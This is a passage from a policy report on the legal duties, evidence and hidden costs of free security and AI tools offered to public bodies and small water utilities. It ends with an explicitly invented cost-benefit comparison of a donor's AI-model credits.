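| A company supplied it as a hosted service, free for a year | The company |
| A company supplied it, and the city retrained it | Possibly the city, if the retraining caused the defect |

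The city's position is uncertain because courts have not yet applied the directive. A body that makes a product for its own use can count as a manufacturer, and so can one that substantially modifies someone else's. The directive also covers products made for a publicly funded service. A city that assembles a chatbot from free parts could therefore be liable for all of them.

The directive does little for a government that adopts a free tool, because only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of data they don't use for work. A city whose servers fail because of a free scanner would have to rely on ordinary contract or negligence law, and the scanner's licence probably disclaims all liability. The directive also doesn't count a leak of personal data as damage, so residents would claim under the GDPR, usually against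 the public body that held the data.

Contract terms can't limit what an injured person may claim under the directive. So Anthropic's $1,000 cap on liability for OSS Scanner would presumably not bind a resident with a valid claim, even if it bound the organisation that signed up.

### Security duties and the free version

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, requires makers of software and connected devices to keep their products secure. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027. They will then normally have to deal with security flaws for at least five years, which would address one of the main worries about free tools, that their makers will stop maintaining them.

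Much free software is outside this protection because, as the European Commission explains, the Act covers open-source software only when someone supplies it commercially. An organisation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use counts as a "steward", with lighter duties. It must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators and report flaws that attackers are exploiting, but regulators can't fine it.

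In July 2026 the Commission adopted guidance on the duties of companies that supply open-source software. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a company that sells an open-source product and also offers a nearly identical free version has only a steward's duties for the free one. An agency that takes the free version therefore gets weaker legal protection for almost the same code. Trivy, the scanner through which attackers reached the Commission's own cloud account, might be an example if its code is close enough to that in Aqua's paid platform.

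A free tool can still count as commercial if the company uses it to make money from other products, or demands personal data for purposes beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. Nvidia's OpenShell could be borderline, because it is free but helps promote a monitor that needs Nvidia hardware. The Act usually doesn't cover software that runs only on the supplier's machines, so it probably excludes many services that usage credits pay for. The guidance isn't legally binding, so courts could decide some of this differently.

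### Public bodies that deploy free AI

The EU's AI Act also exempts open-source systems, but a public body can easily fall outside the exemption. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out the amended text, shows that the exemption does not cover systems supplied or used for a high-risk purpose, or those subject to the Act's bans or transparency rules. High-risk purposes include deciding who gets public benefits, so a city that uses a free, open model to rank benefit claims gets no exemption. The transparency rules cover chatbots that talk to residents and have applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

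The high-risk rules do not cover most security tools. AI that controls a water supply can be high-risk, but the Act's preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity. A water company's AI flaw scanner would therefore normally be exempt, even if the Act's high-risk rules cover the benefits system it scans.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act's dates in July 2026. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the one that ranks benefit claims, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices begin on 2 August 2028.

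The safer reading of *Article 111, EU AI Act* is that public bodies have until 2 August 2030 to bring their old systems into compliance, and that a system new to the market in 2028 must comply from the start. The 2030 date appears in a passage on systems that were on the market before the rules began, which otherwise need to comply only if their design changes significantly. Cooley lists it as a new, later deadline for systems that public authorities use, but the article already contained that date before the amendment.

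A public body that uses a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds a duty to register the use, and EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the rule that public bodies must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. The supplier of a commercial benefits system should already have tested it for that purpose and written the documentation, but perhaps nobody has done this for a general model from a public repository. A city that turns such a model into a tool for ranking claims can count as the tool's provider, and must then do the supplier's work as well as its own.

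### When a scan result creates a duty

A tool can change its adopter's legal position just by producing a report. In 2019 CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to fix critical flaws in their internet-facing systems within 15 days and high-severity ones within 30. Both deadlines ran from when CISA's free scanning service first detected the flaw.

The GDPR doesn't require an organisation to tell the regulator about a flaw that exposes personal data unless someone has used it. Take the town whose free scanner finds that a stranger could read other people's parking payments, and suppose the town is in the EU. It should check its records for signs that someone got in. If someone did, the town has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also record the breach, and tell the residents if the risk to them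 is high.

European regulators treat an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised, and they allow a short investigation first. An alarm from a free monitor therefore doesn't by itself start the 72-hour reporting period, but a town that leaves the alarm unread for a month will struggle to argue that it was still investigating. Orrick reports that the Commission wants "aware" to have the same meaning for manufacturers under the Cyber Resilience Act.

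Written findings can also help the people who sue. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management revealed that hackers had stolen the records of more than 21 million people. Its inspector general had warned for years about its poor security. Under the Privacy Act, victims can claim damages only if the agency's failure was intentional or wilful. In 2019 a federal appeals court let their claims proceed, partly because the agency had ignored those warnings, and in 2022 the government agreed to pay $63 million. Because of that case, a cautious lawyer might advise an agency against using a scanner that would leave it with 108 known, unfixed flaws.

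### Whether not looking is a defence

In the EU, it would be poor advice to refuse security testing. The GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data with suitable measures, including regular security testing, so a public body that refuses to test may already be breaking the law. The UK kept the same rule after leaving the EU. In 2021 hackers got into the UK's Electoral Commission, which held the details of about 40 million voters, through flaws that already had a published fix. The Commission didn't notice until October 2022. The UK's data protection regulator didn't accept this as an excuse and reprimanded the Commission in 2024 for failing to install updates. But a reprimand carries no fine, so a public body could still decide that not knowing about its flaws is the cheaper risk.

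Ignorance has long been a weak defence in American negligence law too. In the 1932 case of the T.J. Hooper, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tug had no working radio to receive the weather forecast. Most tugs didn't carry one, but radios were cheap and the court thought the whole industry should have adopted them. By that reasoning, a free scanner raises the standard of care even for those who turn it down. The EU's liability directive has a similar effect on manufacturers. They can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered, but the test is the best knowledge available anywhere, not what they knew themselves.

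Governments, however, have legal protections that tugboat owners lack. The US federal government is immune from negligence suits over many decisions that involve policy judgement, which may well include how to spend a limited security budget. Under the Privacy Act's wilfulness test, an agency that never scanned its systems could be in a better legal position than one that scanned and ignored the results, unless a court treated the refusal to scan as wilful.

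An example shows when an agency saves money by avoiding a free scanner. Suppose again that the scanner cuts the agency's yearly chance of a $1 million breach from 5% to 4%, ignoring attacks through the scanner itself. After a breach, the agency pays a legal penalty of $100,000 if it didn't know about the flaw and $500,000 if the flaw was on its list. As a worst case, assume that every breach with the scanner comes through a listed flaw.

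| | Average yearly breach damage | Average yearly penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scanner | $50,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 |
| Scanner | $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| No scanner, with the higher penalty for not looking | $50,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |

The agency is $5,000 a year better off without the scanner, even though the scanner prevents a fifth of the breaches. If residents bear the damage and the agency pays only the penalty, refusing the scanner saves it $15,000. The agency has no incentive to refuse if it bears the damage and the penalty for a known flaw is below $375,000, or if the regulator punishes failing to look for flaws as heavily as failing to fix them.

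An agency can also lower the higher penalty by recording which flaws it fixed first, why it left others for later and how it limited the danger in the meantime. These records make it easier to show that it acted reasonably. Scanning alone is not enough, as the Equifax breach showed. The company's security staff ordered an urgent repair of the flaw that criminals later used, then ran a scanner that failed to find the vulnerable system. Equifax still agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with American regulators and states.

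## What free tools have achieved, and a worked comparison of one offer

A free scan helps a public body only if somebody then repairs the flaws it finds. The clearest evidence that free warnings lead to repairs comes from the response to Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 in a common encryption package that let strangers read a server's memory. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Zakir Durumeric and colleagues, describes how they scanned the internet for servers that were still vulnerable and emailed a random half of the operators they could identify. After eight days the patching rate was 39.5% in that half and 26.8% in the half they hadn't yet contacted.

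Most of these operators weren't public bodies, and few flaws get as much news coverage as Heartbleed did. But the emails were sent to operators chosen at random, so they very likely caused the difference. Most of the evidence for free tools given to governments is weaker.

### CISA's free scans

CISA offers public bodies and operators of essential services regular scans of their systems that are exposed to the internet. According to SecurityWeek, scans of a water utility start within 10 days of the paperwork. The utility gets a weekly report, and if CISA finds something urgent, it sends an alert within 24 hours and rescans every 12 hours.

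CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals* gives results for nearly 3,500 organisations that had enrolled before April 2022. Their average number of flaws that attackers were known to be using fell by almost 20%, while exposed services such as remote desktop, which lets people control a computer from elsewhere, fell by 1% or less (Security Boulevard's *CISA Cites Modest Progress in Reducing CVEs* (2023)).

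Dale Peterson, a consultant on the security of industrial equipment, noted that the average fell from 0.47 such flaws per organisation to 0.37 over five months. Across 3,500 organisations, that is about 350 fewer flaws. He called the service a smart move but objected to CISA crediting the drop to a set of security goals it had published in October 2022. He thought the results would have been similar without them.

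He also pointed out that organisations choose to join, so they probably aren't typical. CISA collected and published the figures itself. It had no comparison group, so some of the fall may have happened everywhere as suppliers sent out fixes. Peterson would have preferred to know how long each new flaw stayed open, which CISA could work out from its weekly scans.

Repair deadlines may matter as much as scans. In 2015 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to fix critical flaws within 30 days of a federal scan finding them. The Government Accountability Office, which didn't run the scans, reported in 2020 that compliance had reached 87% by 2017.

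CISA's service has low hidden costs mainly because it needs so little access. The adopter installs nothing and hands over no credentials, only a list of internet addresses. A thief who broke into the service would get a list of weaknesses, which could do harm, but no credentials. Peterson noted that many companies sell a similar or more thorough scan, so an adopter could replace the service. Handling a list that averages less than half a known exploited flaw takes far less work than handling the 400 reports that swamped the half-time engineer, although the weekly reports also cover less urgent matters.

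By July 2023, 165 of about 168,000 drinking water and wastewater systems, or one in a thousand, had joined CISA's vulnerability scanning service, according to WaterISAC, which shares warnings among water utilities. WaterISAC says many of those saw a significant reduction in flaws in the first months. It was still promoting the service in 2026, when its *CISA Releases Vulnerability Scanning Testimonial Fact Sheet* relayed praise from utilities, but testimonials don't show how many flaws the utilities fixed.

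### Warnings that reach the wrong people

An independent Dutch study suggests that scans are accurate and that problems arise afterwards. In *The Unpatchables*, Ethembabaoglu, van Wegberg and colleagues (2024) used public scan data to look for vulnerable machines in 322 Dutch municipalities, which get free warnings from a shared emergency response team. They then interviewed 29 security staff who worked for 54 of the municipalities. Every machine flagged as vulnerable that they checked with the staff was in fact vulnerable.

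The interviews covered 33 such machines, and the response team and the municipal IT departments agreed on who was responsible for only 9 of them. Another 18 were on the response team's list, but the departments didn't accept responsibility for them, so a warning would go to people who thought the machine was somebody else's. The departments ran the other 6, but the response team didn't know that and couldn't warn them. In most cases where a municipality hadn't patched a machine, the staff hadn't known it was vulnerable.

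A small utility can avoid much of this by checking that the list of addresses it gives CISA includes equipment that contractors installed. The check might take an afternoon, and it costs much less than a second scanner.

### Certificates that renew themselves

A website certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site and encrypt the traffic between them. Site owners used to buy certificates, install them by hand and remember to replace them. In December 2015 a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group, opened Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates for free. A small program on the server proves that the owner controls the site, installs the certificate and renews it.

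Josh Aas and colleagues, some of whom built Let's Encrypt, reported in 2019 that the service had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names. The share of pages that Firefox loads over encrypted connections rose from about 40% when the service opened to about 80% later. The Firefox figures come from Mozilla, which makes the browser and helped found Let's Encrypt, but Google's data from its own browser show a similar rise.

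Let's Encrypt was only one reason more websites adopted encryption. Google had begun to favour encrypted sites in its search results, and from 2018 its browser labelled unencrypted sites "Not secure". The US government had also told its agencies in 2015 to encrypt their public websites. Still, a free certificate that renews itself removes the two main obstacles for a parish council, which are the price and the need for someone to remember the renewal date. Large governments can miss renewals too. During the federal shutdown of January 2019, the internet company Netcraft found that more than 80 certificates on US government sites had expired, leaving some sites unreachable.

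Several features keep the hidden costs low. The secret key never leaves the adopter's server. Other issuers support the same method of requesting certificates, so an adopter can switch by changing a few settings. Browsers reject a faulty certificate immediately, so the adopter is unlikely to mistake it for a working one.

In March 2020 Let's Encrypt found a bug in its checks and said it would cancel about 3 million certificates within days. It then left more than a million of them in place to avoid breaking sites whose owners hadn't yet replaced theirs. Criminals can get free certificates too. In 2017 Vincent Lynch, who worked for a company that sells certificates, counted more than 15,000 from Let's Encrypt with "PayPal" in the site name, and estimated that nearly all belonged to fraudulent sites. These sites harmed people who had learned to trust the browser's padlock symbol, rather than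 the councils and businesses that used the service properly.

### Water utilities after the summer of 2026

Cybersecurity Dive reported that attackers with suspected links to Iran hit water utilities in at least 12 US states in July 2026, causing several temporary shutoffs and often locking operators out of their networks. Casey (2026) reported attacks on more than 30 water systems in Minnesota and nine in Michigan.

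The only evidence that free credits helped the affected utilities comes from the donor, OpenAI, which says teams reviewed code and settings and tested their repairs while the water kept running. The company didn't name the utilities or say how many accepted help or how many flaws they fixed.

Code review may also have been the wrong remedy for many utilities. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI concluded that small utilities are at risk when their control systems can be reached directly from the internet. The usual remedy is to disconnect the equipment or put it behind a secure login, which takes someone who knows the plant. CISA's scan might not have flagged the exposed systems either. Peterson wrote in 2023 that it looked for risky services such as Telnet but not for Modbus, a common language for controlling industrial equipment. CISA may have widened the scan since.

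Volunteers have done some of this hands-on work. DEF CON Franklin, which grew out of the DEF CON hacker conference, has sent 27 volunteers to 21 utilities in seven states since late 2024. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they helped staff change default passwords, map their networks and write plans for responding to an attack. Nobody has measured whether these utilities suffer fewer break-ins, but staff praised the help. Chelsie Johnson, who runs public works in Wilder, Idaho, learned to set up multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and then showed her counterparts in neighbouring towns how to do it.

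The same volunteers reviewed the free services that security companies offered to water utilities and found most of them useless. Jake Braun, who founded the project, called them "free like a puppy". Some services required an expensive device, and one kind of free monitoring needed a paid consultant to interpret the data.

A successor project, the Water Watch Center, is meant to remove the consultant's bill. Franklin and the National Rural Water Association launched it in August 2026, and it pays security firms to watch utilities' networks for intruders. By November it was working with utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). Teale (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*, reported that more than 100 systems had contacted the center, which indicates interest but doesn't show how many attacks it stopped.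 The utilities get both the alarms and someone to read them, but they depend on the center being able to keep paying the firms.

Texas is the first state in a federal pilot, Project Watershed 250, that gives utilities free tools from companies including Microsoft and Google (Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead "Project Watershed 250" cybersecurity pilot*). The pilot began on 31 August and lasts six months, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026), so it is too early for results.

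### How many utilities finish a free programme

*Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, from the Cyber Readiness Institute, gives unusually frank figures for a donor. The institute, with sponsorship from Microsoft, offered utilities free security training and a coach. Of the 113 utilities that submitted interest forms, 72 started the training and 43 finished. More than 90% of the 57 people who answered the institute's survey said they understood the basics better. Respondents most often named a lack of security staff (26 answers) and a lack of funding (24) as things that might stop them from acting on the training.

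Almost certainly, 33 of the 60 coached utilities finished (55%), compared with 10 of the 12 working alone (83%). The institute reported 76.7% for coached utilities and 23.3% for those working alone, and concluded that free help isn't enough and that coaching makes the difference. Those figures can't be completion rates, because 76.7% of 60 is 46 and only 43 utilities finished in total. They add up to 100% and match 33 and 10 out of 43, so they are almost certainly each group's share of the finishers.

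The pilot doesn't support the claim that coaching raised completion. It doesn't show that coaches do harm either, because utilities that turned one down may have had more capable staff, and 12 is a small number.

### The MS-ISAC pilot

Nobody has yet published an evaluation of OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC. The Center for Internet Security (2026) says participants will vary in size, region and experience, and that it will publish guidance and lessons. The center aims to learn whether AI helps participants detect risks sooner and make better decisions about what to fix first.

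The center has lost its federal funding for MS-ISAC, and OpenAI sells the product, so both have reasons to want a good result. Neither mentioned a comparison group. They could create one by giving half of the next applicants access three months before the rest and comparing how quickly each half repairs its flaws. Measuring the hours staff spend on each repair would be just as useful. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* cites a 2024 survey in which 80% of respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees.

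### One offer to a small water utility

The figures in this example are invented because nobody has measured most of the quantities that matter. A donor offers a small utility six months of credits for an AI security model that reads the utility's code and settings, reports flaws and can install fixes.

Over the six months, the model cuts the chance of a $1 million breach from 10% to 4%, an expected benefit of $60,000. Setup takes 300 hours, and checking findings and testing repairs takes another 500, for a total of $40,000 at $50 an hour. The model's credentials let it change the utility's systems, which adds a 0.5% chance of a $3 million break-in, an expected loss of $15,000. Switching suppliers afterwards would cost the utility $30,000, so the donor can charge that much above the market price in the next contract. Apart from this premium, the comparison treats any later service as worth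 what it costs.

The utility could instead accept the offer on four conditions:

1. The model can read systems but not change them.
2. The utility can export the findings in an ordinary format.
3. Access ends on a fixed date, with no automatic charges.
4. The utility keeps the checks it already had.

With read-only access, staff install the repairs themselves and complete fewer of them, so the chance of a breach falls only to 5%. They also connect fewer systems, which saves 200 hours of setup. Someone who stole the credentials could copy plans but not operate the pumps, which cuts the damage to $600,000. The other conditions let the utility leave at no cost, so it pays no premium.

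| Thousands of dollars (invented) | Decline | Accept as offered | Accept with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| Staff work | 0 | −40 | −30 |
| Added attack risk | 0 | −15 | −3 |
| Later price premium | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | −25 | +17 |

Limiting access improves the total by $12,000, and removing the premium improves it by $30,000. If the utility could get only one of these changes, it should take the second, which turns the loss of $25,000 into a gain of $5,000. Limiting access alone would still leave it $13,000 worse off.

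### Which figures decide the result

The next table shows the value at which each figure would bring the total to zero if the others stayed the same.

| Thousands of dollars | As offered | Break-even | With conditions | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 60 | 85 | 50 | 33 |
| Staff work | 40 | 15 | 30 | 47 |
| Added attack risk | 15 | None: still −10 at zero risk | 3 | 20 |
| Later price premium | 30 | 5 | 0 | 17 |

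With the conditions in place, a rough estimate of the attack risk is enough, because the risk would have to be almost seven times as high to cancel the gain. The benefit and the staff time need more careful estimates, because the offer stops being worthwhile if the benefit is a third lower than expected, or if an hour of staff time is worth more than about $78. The 600 hours are also more than half of one person's working time for six months, and a utility with three employees may not have that much time available, whatever its hourly value.

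Suppose a burst main takes the technician away after 200 hours, 100 of them spent on setup. The utility gets a fifth of the benefit, worth $10,000, but the work costs $10,000 and the added risk costs $3,000, so it loses $3,000. In the training pilot, 29 of the 72 utilities that started didn't finish. If this utility had the same 40% chance of stopping early, its average gain would fall from $17,000 to $9,000, and the offer would still be worth accepting.

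The fourth condition guards against false assurance. If the utility cancelled a $5,000 inspection that had been preventing $25,000 of expected damage, the $17,000 gain would become a $3,000 loss.

### A utility with no other protection

If the utility had no security checks at all, its chance of a breach over the six months would be 18%, and the model would cut it to 6% as offered or 8% with the conditions. The benefit would double, to $120,000 or $100,000. The utility would gain $35,000 by accepting the offer as it stands and $67,000 by accepting it with the conditions. Even if the technician stopped after 200 hours, the utility would gain $7,000 from the conditional offer.

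A utility in this position should therefore accept even poor terms if it can't get better ones. The conditions are still worth having, though less so than before, because they now reduce the benefit by $20,000 instead of $10,000. If they always reduced it by a sixth, the unrestricted offer would become better once its benefit passed $312,000. That is far above the figures here but might be realistic for a large city under active attack.

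A utility that declines the credits could still use an external scan like CISA's. The scan might take 120 hours of work and bring a $20,000 benefit, with no added risk or premium, for a gain of $14,000. That is about $117 per hour of staff time, compared with $28 for the AI model on the better terms. An unprotected utility with only 120 hours to spare should take the scan. If the original utility has time for both, and the scan finds a fifth of what the model would have found, the model adds $7,000 to the gain.

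### The conditions in published guidance

Most of these conditions have support in official guidance, though none of that guidance covers gifts to small utilities. In December 2025 CISA, Australia's cybersecurity agency and several partners published principles for using AI with equipment that controls physical processes. The principles favor designs that send data out of the control network over those that give an AI system a standing connection into it. This is stricter than allowing read-only access, because even a read-only connection gives an attacker somewhere to start.

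In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies buying AI to protect themselves against lock-in with contract terms on clear pricing and on moving data and models to another supplier. The UK's 2020 AI procurement guidelines also warn about lock-in. In its policy on open-source software, the British government has long told buyers to compare total lifetime costs, including the cost of leaving. An agency that followed this policy would count the $30,000 switching cost before accepting the free period. After testing accessibility checkers, the UK's Government Digital Service also advised keeping older checks.

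The guidance gives less advice about the fixed end date, probably because a paid contract already has one. With credits, the date matters most if the donor holds the utility's payment details or if staff have no plan for the week after the credits end.

A small utility has little power to negotiate and may not have time to read the guidance. The Cyber Readiness Institute noted that utilities found official advice scattered and hard to connect to daily work, and the US Environmental Protection Agency issued another procurement checklist in October 2025. But the utility can meet most of the conditions without the donor's agreement. It can create a read-only account, keep its inspection and put the end date in the calendar.

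It does need the donor's help with exports and later prices. OpenAI's half-price terms for governments cover Daybreak Blue but not Daybreak Red. A utility that comes to rely on the specialised models should budget for the higher price, and a rural water cooperative should ask whether it counts as a government body. Staff can test the exports by moving one week's findings into their own spreadsheet before they connect anything else.
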